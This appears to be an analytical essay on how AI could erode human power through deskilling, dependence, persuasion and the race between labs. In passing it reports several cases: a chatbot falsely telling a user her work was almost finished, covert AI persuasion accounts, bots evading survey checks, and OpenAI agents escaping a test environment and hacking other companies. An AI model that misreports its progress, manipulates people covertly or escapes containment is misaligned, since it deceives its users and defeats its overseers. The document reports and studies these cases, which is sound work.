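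So a token tax is mainly a way to pay for public services and incomes. If it succeeded, the government would depend more on AI companies and less on its citizens, which would bring it closer to the problem of the oil states. Irwin and colleagues argue that legislators should act before they lose their reasons to. A law that gave everyone a fixed share of the revenue might help, but Alaska's experience shows its limits. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to save money, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. In 2018 voters elected a new governor who had promised to restore the full payment. Residents therefore still had some influence over the dividend, but through their votes rather than through owning a share of the oil.

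## Does relying on AI weaken people's capacity to act?

People may come to rely more on AI as employers' need for workers declines. Someone who relies on an AI system can usually do more than before, but may still be losing power. Whether they are depends on what they can do with the system, what they can do without it, and who can take it away.

Suppose a household in the irrigated valley harvests 60 sacks of grain a year using its own judgement. It then subscribes to an AI adviser that tells it when to plant and water, and the harvest rises to 80. Ten years later the adviser has improved and the harvest is 90, but the household has forgotten how to read the soil and would get only 45 sacks without the adviser.

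In the first year, the supplier could charge at most 20 sacks, because at any higher price the household would do better by cancelling and going back to 60. After ten years, the supplier can charge up to 45. If it charges 40, the household keeps 50 sacks, which is less than it had before it used the adviser but more than the 45 it would have if it cancelled. If the household had kept its skills, it could always have gone back to 60 sacks, so it would not have been willing to pay a price that left it with less than that.

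The household's dependence on the supplier can therefore grow because the tool improves or because the household loses skill. A rival supplier who offered the same advice for 5 sacks would remove most of the first supplier's power but would not restore the household's skill. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power would reflect the danger of losing that skill only if its predictions included the possibility of the household being cut off from the adviser.

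### Do doctors get worse when AI helps them?

The best-known evidence that using AI can weaken a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so hospitals track how often each doctor finds at least one. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the change, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the software. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

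The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The second group of patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but that should have raised the detection rate. Zhou is more concerned that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking or make clear how patients ended up in the group examined without AI. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of doctors losing skills only in this study.

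A Norwegian trial had a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted how often each doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

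| Doctors | Before | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in their other examinations, and that the effect wears off once doctors stop using it. One possible mechanism is that doctors move their eyes less when software searches the screen for them.

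The Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss, however. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss, and some of them did fewer than thirty examinations in the last phase. But the trial is a good reason not to treat the Polish result as established.

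Even a temporary loss of skill matters if the tool can fail without warning, because a less capable doctor would examine patients in the following weeks. The loss also makes the tool look better than it is. In 44 randomized trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. Budzyń and colleagues wonder whether part of that gap arose because using AI had made doctors worse at working without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to judge without knowing whether the doctors in the comparison groups had used AI before. Similarly, after ten years the adviser seems to be worth 45 sacks a year to the household in the valley, because the household would lose that much by cancelling, but the adviser has raised the harvest by only 30.

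### Can AI make people more capable without it?

AI does not weaken everyone who uses it. Several AI tutors have improved what students can do after the tutoring ends. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and then tested them on questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Students learned as much from the AI tutors as from the human ones.

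The effect depends a good deal on what the AI does for the student. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practised with GPT-4. Those who could ask it anything solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version that gave only tutor-like guidance did not have this effect. Judged by practice scores alone, the students with unrestricted access would have seemed more successful.

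Four trials reported in 2026 had mixed results. The table gives their results in standard deviations so that different tests can be compared. A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

| Where | What students used | Change in scores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 universities | AI tools designed by their own instructors | +0.32 |
| 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone | Google's Gemini, in pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | +0.26 |
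| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | An AI tutor they could click on during maths practice | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| One US university | An AI tutor built into the course | −0.37 |

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that AI can build skills people keep, because most of the exams were on paper and supervised. In Sierra Leone, the AI was only one part of the lesson, and teachers set the goals, wrote the opening questions and led a discussion afterwards, according to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Students who were already good at mathematics gained more, so AI lessons could widen the gap between students even while they help on average.

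The Tennessee trial shows fairly little about what AI does to people who rely on it, because the students hardly relied on it. The typical student sent the tutor a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from the same practice software without AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with more than 6,000 students in the same district, which is more informative about how assisted and unassisted work differ. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

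The fall in grades comes from *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu et al., 2026), which compared sections of the same course taught by 30 instructors. The fall is larger than any of the gains, so good results elsewhere don't guarantee that a given tutor will help. The trials differ in subject, age group and design, so an average would not mean much. Together with the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, they suggest that people keep more of what they learn when the AI leaves the thinking to them. An employer who only wants the work finished has little reason to set up AI that way.

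### Do people notice?

People who use AI every day tend to feel that it makes them more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 such people in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Participants said that AI helped them finish tasks, think clearly, handle their emotions and deal with other people. Fewer felt better able to influence large systems and institutions, and a German actor spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society.

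These feelings did not depend much on whether the AI worked. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It kept telling her the work was almost finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt that over time it had helped her reach more of her potential. Since she could still do the task alone, she had a stressful night but did not lose the meeting. Someone who had never learned to make a presentation might have felt just as capable until the chatbot failed.

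Some participants suspected that they were losing skills. One caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head. But none of them planned to use AI less. Participants with the least stable lives reported the largest gains and used AI for the most sensitive matters, so those with the fewest alternatives probably depended on it most.

Beacock and colleagues recruited only people who used AI daily, so they would have missed anyone who had tried it and given up. They also did not test what participants could do with or without AI. Their study is good evidence about why people keep using AI, but it can't show whether those people had become more capable.

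### Handing over beliefs, values and decisions

People can also keep all their skills and still let an AI lead them away from what they would have believed or chosen. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They distinguished three kinds of distortion:

- *Reality distortion*: the AI encourages a false belief, for example by confirming someone's suspicion that the government is following them.
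- *Value judgement distortion*: the person lets the AI decide what is right or wrong, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: the person hands over an action that ought to express their own values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the AI wrote it.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. They also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user returning to say they regretted sending a message.

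| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column also covers conversations with only moderate potential, which is why signs of distorted action can be more common than severe potential for it. Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind.

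These rates are low, but a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The rates are also rough estimates. A Claude model rated the conversations, and its ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-step scale from none to severe. The study probably undercounts actual distortion, since most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not track whether anyone grew more dependent over months. The study also covers only Claude, and two of the four researchers work for its maker.

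According to Anthropic, people usually asked the AI what to do or whether they were in the wrong and accepted the answer with little resistance, without the AI pushing them in any direction. Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. That share fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their values, but stayed above it when someone had apparently come to believe something false.

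Ratings therefore reveal a problem only when people notice that something has gone wrong. This matters because AI companies use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented prompts, designed to invite distortion, to test a model that scores possible replies during training. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common distorting replies were. So the model's scores did not reflect users' apparent preference for such replies, but they did not correct for it either.

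Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unknown. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Models may also have made fewer simple errors, which would have reduced ordinary complaints and left these conversations as a larger share of those rated.

### Why counting AI use is not enough

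David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks that measuring how much people use AI would be a misleading way to track whether they are losing power to it, because it does not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, everyone might use AI to write all their code without losing any power that matters.

The conversation study supports this. Software development came up in about 40% of conversations, but fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for distortion. Relationships and lifestyle came up far less often, but about 8% of those conversations had that potential. If programmers and lonely people both doubled their use of Claude, a count of conversations would mostly reflect the programmers' use.

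Krueger suggests combining figures on use with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. These could show whether a manager still weighs the AI's recommendations or simply approves them. But Beacock and colleagues' participants felt empowered even by a tool that had failed them, so interviews would work better alongside tests. A hospital could compare its doctors' detection rates on days with and without the software, and ask how long switching suppliers would take.

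### Who can take the tool away?

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. Few people can still navigate by the stars, but satellite navigation gets people where they want to go more reliably. This is right as long as the signal remains available. The United States government runs GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. In 2015 the US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars, partly because an enemy might attack the satellites or jam their signals.

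AI users had a similar experience in 2026. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). For 19 days Anthropic's customers could do less with AI, though their own knowledge and abilities had not changed and neither they nor Anthropic had chosen the withdrawal.

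The harm was limited because customers could turn to older models or other companies, so they lost only the difference between the best model and the next best. Having several suppliers protects customers well if one company raises its prices or goes bankrupt, but less well against a government with authority over all the suppliers. According to the same analysis, OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, which in practice created a licensing system. People who run a model on their own computers are harder to cut off, but the models they can run are usually weaker.

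The government already had this power a month before June 12, when customers may have thought that only Anthropic could cut them off. There may be good reasons for a government to have the power to withdraw a dangerous model. In Philip Pettit's terms, whether the government dominates the people who rely on that model depends on whether it must take their interests into account, for example by giving reasons that a court can review.

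### From weaker individuals to a weaker society

Most people in rich countries cannot grow their own food or set a broken bone, but this does not weaken their societies, because other people can. A society loses a skill only when too few people have it to do the work, check the results and teach others.

This could happen if everyone relies on the same system. Suppose each of the valley's hundred households has an AI adviser that ruins its harvest one year in twenty. If the advisers are all different and fail independently, about five households lose their crop in a typical year, and the other 95 can feed them. If all the households use the same adviser, nothing goes wrong in most years, but when the adviser fails, all hundred lose their crop and nobody has grain to share. Each household's risk is 5% either way, so a household that considers only its own odds will see no reason to avoid the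 adviser that everyone else uses.

Competition can also spread a loss of skill. Sharma and colleagues expect people to face competition from others who use AI before they face it from AI systems working alone. If people who use AI are faster, they may win the work even when the results reflect their own values less well. Someone who preferred to keep working unaided, and so kept the skill, might then be unable to earn a living from it.

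A society also needs people who can tell when the system is wrong. To find out whether colonoscopy software misses some kinds of growth, somebody has to find the growths it missed. This might take only a few experts, but experts start as beginners, and beginners learn from the routine work that AI often does best. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving the software mainly to trainees and doctors early in their careers, because it helps them most. That seems sensible for today's patients, and the Norwegian trainees kept their skills. But each of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the result may not hold for doctors who use the software from their first day.

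How much a lost skill matters depends on how quickly people would need it back. If doctors can recover a skill within a few weeks, a hospital can postpone some examinations, but a pilot whose autopilot switches itself off may have less than a minute to respond. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation could make them slower to recover control of an aircraft. Airlines can keep manual flying as a fallback because their aircraft still have pilots and manual controls. A company that has dismissed its accountants and thrown out its old software would have to replace both before it could do its accounts without AI.

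Krueger is sceptical of this line of argument. Many people now understand gradual disempowerment mainly as a loss of human abilities such as critical thinking, but Krueger does not see how such a loss would necessarily lead to total disempowerment.

This doubt seems justified, because losing skills is neither necessary nor sufficient for a society to lose power. People can relearn a skill if they have time, teachers and a reason to, and a society that has lost many skills could still decide what its AI systems should aim for. People could also lose their influence without losing any skills, as a worker does when a machine can do the same job for a fifth of the price.

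They could still make other losses worse. Suppose the valley's shared adviser slowly began to favour whichever crops its supplier wanted to buy. Households that could still assess the soil themselves might notice within a season or two and go back to their own judgement. The others would have nothing to compare the advice with, and even if they found out, they would have to live on 45 sacks while they learned to farm again.

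## Could people lose the ability to act together?

If the valley's shared adviser began to favour its supplier's crops, one household could do little except cancel. A hundred households could threaten to cancel together, and the supplier would probably give in. To act together, they would have to be in touch, know that their neighbours were also unhappy, agree on what had happened to their harvests, and trust one another not to accept a private discount once the boycott began. AI could affect each of these conditions, sometimes for the better.

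### Meeting and needing one another

When the households dug out the canal by hand, they met every March and could compare complaints about the warden. Once a machine does the dredging, they no longer have those conversations.

The philosopher Juri Viehoff makes a similar argument about offices in APA's *AI Agents and Solidarity at Work*. He imagines an engineer who keeps a good job while AI agents gradually replace all of their colleagues. Viehoff distinguishes the solidarity of people who make something together from the solidarity of workers who share a weak position relative to their employer, and he thinks the engineer loses both. AI agents cannot join a strike, and the engineer has no human colleagues left with whom to discover a shared grievance. Software that schedules and ranks people individually also sets the remaining workers against one another.

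Viehoff offers no data, and his argument is strongest for someone who works alone. If a firm goes from four hundred engineers to four, those four may find it easier to organise because, as Mancur Olson argued, small groups can act together more easily than large ones. Their main problem is that the AI agents would keep working during a strike. In most workplaces, the loss of leverage therefore looks like a bigger threat to unions than the loss of coworkers. American unions also shrank long before AI agents existed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the share of employees in unions fell from 20.1% in 1983 to 9.9% in 2024.

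AI has also given people new reasons to meet. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use it. In a Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed building data centres in their area, including 63% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. A protester in Sugarloaf Township, Pennsylvania, described meeting people there who disagreed about many other things. But a data centre is unusually easy to protest against because it has an address and an owner, whereas people who lose their colleagues one at a time have no such place to gather.

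### Knowing what other people think

Mark Granovetter and Timur Kuran explained that people often wait to act until they see enough others acting, and may hide their views until then. To act together, people therefore need a fairly accurate picture of what others think. Automated accounts can distort that picture by making a small group look like a movement or by convincing a majority that hardly anyone agrees with them.

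People could fake public comments on a large scale before modern AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 7.7 million submitted by one college student. Repeated wording helped researchers spot many of the fakes, but a language model can word every comment differently.

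In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds and award a "delta" to anyone who succeeds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and earned more than 100 deltas. The researchers decided not to publish the study after users objected that nobody had asked for their consent. People on this forum want to hear opposing arguments, so the deltas are weak evidence about persuasion elsewhere. The researchers also reported that no user had said they suspected AI wrote the comments, which is more worrying than the number of deltas.

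Opinion polls are another way to learn what others think. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch bots and careless people. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. That number is small mainly because the race was close, and a shift of this size is within a poll's normal margin of error, but checks that miss one fake respondent may also miss a thousand.

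Both studies show what automated accounts could do, but they don't measure how many are operating or how much they have changed people's idea of public opinion.

*Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?* (Ohly, 2024) draws a more general worry from Hannah Arendt's work. On Ohly's reading, AI cannot act politically, because it cannot share an opinion or begin something new with others, but it can occupy the space in which people do these things. If nobody can tell whether a person or a machine is speaking, speakers can disown their words by blaming a machine. Ohly also cites ChatGPT's habit of giving balanced answers instead of taking sides, but this is weak evidence, because developers can easily train or instruct a model to argue for one side. The point about disowning words matters more, because a group depends on its members' promises, which are worth little if members can plausibly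 deny having made them.

Groups can protect themselves by relying on signals that are difficult to fake, such as turning up in person or signing under a verified name. This is easy for the valley's households and much harder for a national movement whose members have never met.

### Can chatbots change what people believe?

Someone who could change many people's beliefs at once could stop a group from forming or turn an existing one to another purpose. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. When the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as it could, opinions moved by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. When they told it to use facts and evidence, opinions moved by 10.6 points.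 A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained for one of the models, GPT-4o.

Giving a model personal information about each person added only about 0.4 points to its persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting such information. Training a model specifically to persuade made more difference. It raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Many organisations could therefore have a persuasive chatbot, and no single ruler would necessarily control what everyone believes. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so people might hear more falsehoods from every side.

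A group depends more on what its members do than on their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk with a model for about seven minutes, then gave them the chance to sign a real petition under their own name. People the model had tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in another, than people who had talked with it about something neutral.

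Most of this increase came from people who already supported the cause, while most changes of opinion came from people who did not. The approach that relied on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures. Organisers spend much of their time getting sympathisers to do something, so AI might help people act together. But signing a petition is much easier than going on strike, and people who sign alone after talking to a chatbot have not promised one another anything.

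Both teams paid people to have these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

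The eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the secret persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the secret persuasion grew over time.

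This is partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants in the secret group had encountered it, and 40% never did. But this cannot explain the whole difference. If those 40% did not change their views, the average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A passing remark apparently has much less effect than a discussion of the subject. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to praise social media. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

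Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. A company that wanted to change people's opinions would have to argue openly, which governments could regulate more easily and users might resent. This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change a nation's opinions. But the evidence covers only one issue and only what the chatbot added to conversations. A chatbot that left out certain facts or never mentioned a protest would not have to wait for a chance to raise the subject.

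Changing the chatbot's home page was more effective than the secret instructions. When the researchers put an economics story and suggested economic topics there, the share of participants who had encountered the subject rose from a third to 60% within three weeks. Whoever designs the home page can influence what people discuss, which is close to the control of the agenda that Bachrach and Baratz described.

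### What did election advertising show?

American campaigns have adopted AI very quickly. They and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). In an earlier count reported by Rogelberg, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by October 11, with $137 million spent on them. More than 70% did not disclose the AI. Some campaigns disclose it voluntarily, and Democrats wanted to make disclosure compulsory if they won Congress, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026).

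These figures measure how much campaigns use AI, not whether the ads changed any votes. The count includes videos that use AI for a stock image, such as a handshake. It also includes deepfakes, such as an ad by Ken Paxton, a Republican Senate candidate in Texas, in which an AI-generated version of his opponent writes in a Bible with a crayon. Such ads may hurt the candidate who runs them, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

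Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, worries that voters will stop believing anything because they cannot tell what is true. This may hinder joint action more than a shared false belief, which people can still act on together, though unwisely. If they distrust every report, they may never agree that there is a problem.

People learn about shared problems partly through local news, where it is also becoming harder to know who is writing. Deck quotes an investigation by Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site, into local sites that bots may be running. On one of them, at least three journalists had author pages with stories they did not write and photographs of other people. This single investigation does not show how common such sites are.

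### Why competitors may be unable to stop

People can know one another, agree on the facts and want the same thing, yet still fail to act because nobody can rely on the others to keep an agreement. The AI companies are an example. In July 2026, 1,224 of their employees signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the letter and an early tally, in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

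Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a well-known puzzle in game theory. Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, and each rates the possible results out of 10:

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 8 | 2 |
| The company races | 10 | 5 |

The company is better off racing whatever the rival does, since it gets 10 rather than 8 if the rival holds back, and 5 rather than 2 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 5, although both would have preferred 8. Neither has gained power over the other. Both have lost control over the pace of AI, and nobody else has gained it. This resembles Arendt's rule by Nobody, except that everyone knows who is making the decisions.

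A small change in the numbers makes the problem much easier. If the companies fear an accident so much that racing ahead alone is worth only 7 to them, each would rather slow down as long as it knew the other would too, so they would need only a way to check on each other. With the original numbers, they would also need penalties, because each could gain by breaking the agreement.

It is hard to know which version is closer to the truth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, which led it to pause part of its model development. These statements suggest that the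 fear of an accident is real. But the companies also have investors to satisfy, and about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators would help check compliance. Limits on pace are harder because, as Amodei notes, some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, for the good reason that companies that can agree to slow down for safety might also agree to keep prices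 high or newcomers out.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026, Anthropic slowed down without waiting for an agreement. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In a passage that appears in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

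The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is low partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Both judgements can be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead while the world gains a few days. Similarly, a household that digs the canal alone does all the work but hardly improves the harvest. The delay shows that a company can stop briefly on its own, so competition leaves companies some choice. It also suggests that a brief stop by one company achieves little.

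Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for something else anyway. Another reader replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. Rivals deciding whether to slow down too would face the same uncertainty, which is a good argument for embedded evaluators.

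Other measures might do more. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better models. Lifland predicts that if it kept doing this while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later than it otherwise would. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about two months. Lifland thinks even this is far too little and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so it would probably need China's agreement to slow down for that long.

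Amodei disagrees about how much restraint is desirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. So the companies' failure to stop is not purely a failure to coordinate, since some of the people involved would choose to continue, at a slower pace, even if an agreement to stop were available.

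He also thinks that competition can spread good practices without any agreement. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies soon become more interested in adopting it. This is plausible for practices that attract staff or customers and don't cost much. There is less reason to expect rivals to copy a long delay, because they could fall behind.

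### Can AI help people agree?

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. Members of a small British group each wrote down their opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system picked the draft that would win a vote based on those rankings. Members then criticised the draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together.

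This succeeded in finding words that people with different views could accept. But the participants did not have to carry out what they agreed on, so nobody had a reason to cheat. The valley's households could all endorse a well-written statement about clean canals and still not turn up to clean them in March.

Later uses have been larger but harder to evaluate. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the Bowling Green area in Kentucky took part in an online consultation about its future. They proposed about 4,000 ideas and voted on one another's, and Google's AI summarised the results. Large majorities supported many of the ideas. Residents could learn from this that they agreed more than they had thought, which would help with the problem of hidden opinions. However, people chose whether to take part, and there was no similar town without the AI for comparison.

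Researchers are working on many other tools. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook whose chapters propose AI that would check facts in a debate, keep track of unresolved disagreements or help people turn everyday experience into arguments. One chapter is about whether language models are consistent and reasonable enough to support deliberation. Most of this work concerns how people reach a decision. Whether officials then act on that decision is a separate question, as it was for Habermas's communicative power.

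Whoever runs the mediator also gains some power. A system that can find the statement most likely to unite a group could presumably also find the one most likely to divide it. Whoever chooses the question can keep other questions from coming up. A group that relies on such a system needs to be able to check it or switch to another.

### Bargaining over data

AI companies need text, images and other information that people produce, which could give those people leverage. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, explain why individuals can rarely use this leverage. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. AI companies can also easily replace any one writer or newspaper.

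Suppose a hundred newspapers can supply an AI company with recent local news, which would be worth $10 million a year to the company. Losing any one newspaper would cost the company perhaps $10,000, so that is the most a single newspaper could demand. If each settled for this, together they would get $1 million. If all hundred negotiated together and could keep the company from copying their work, they could demand up to $10 million. Negotiating together is the fourth of Emerson's remedies for dependence, in which the weaker side deprives the stronger of its alternatives.

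Vincent and colleagues want trusted organisations to negotiate on behalf of journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users, both over money and over how companies may use the data. Competition law could hinder this too, since a joint refusal to sell can look like a cartel, and they ask regulators to clarify which arrangements are legal. A newspaper would also be tempted to leave the group and sell on its own. Producers can withhold only what they have not yet published, because companies already hold huge collections of older material.

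No trial has shown how much producers could gain from the proposal. However, Yahoo became the first company to take out a collective licence for AI use of publishers' content, according to a Digiday report that Deck quotes. Payments depend on how much of a publisher's work the AI uses and whether it credits the publisher. Yahoo's licence shows that such a deal is possible, but the main test is whether the largest AI developers will sign when they could try to do without the publishers.

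### What voters and governments did in late 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after candidates of both parties had campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says that AI probably did not decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reports that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring more safety did well. The result shows that money and AI-made ads did not guarantee success, and that voters could still replace their lawmakers. It does not yet show that voters can change what AI companies do, because strong legislation would need President Trump's signature.

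In September the companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, called for industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Under a timetable that Reuters reported in December, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The rivals accepted the same deadline, which is evidence that they can coordinate when a government brings them together. But the accord is voluntary, and while auditors could reassure companies that would rather slow down together, they would not deter a company that would gain by racing alone.

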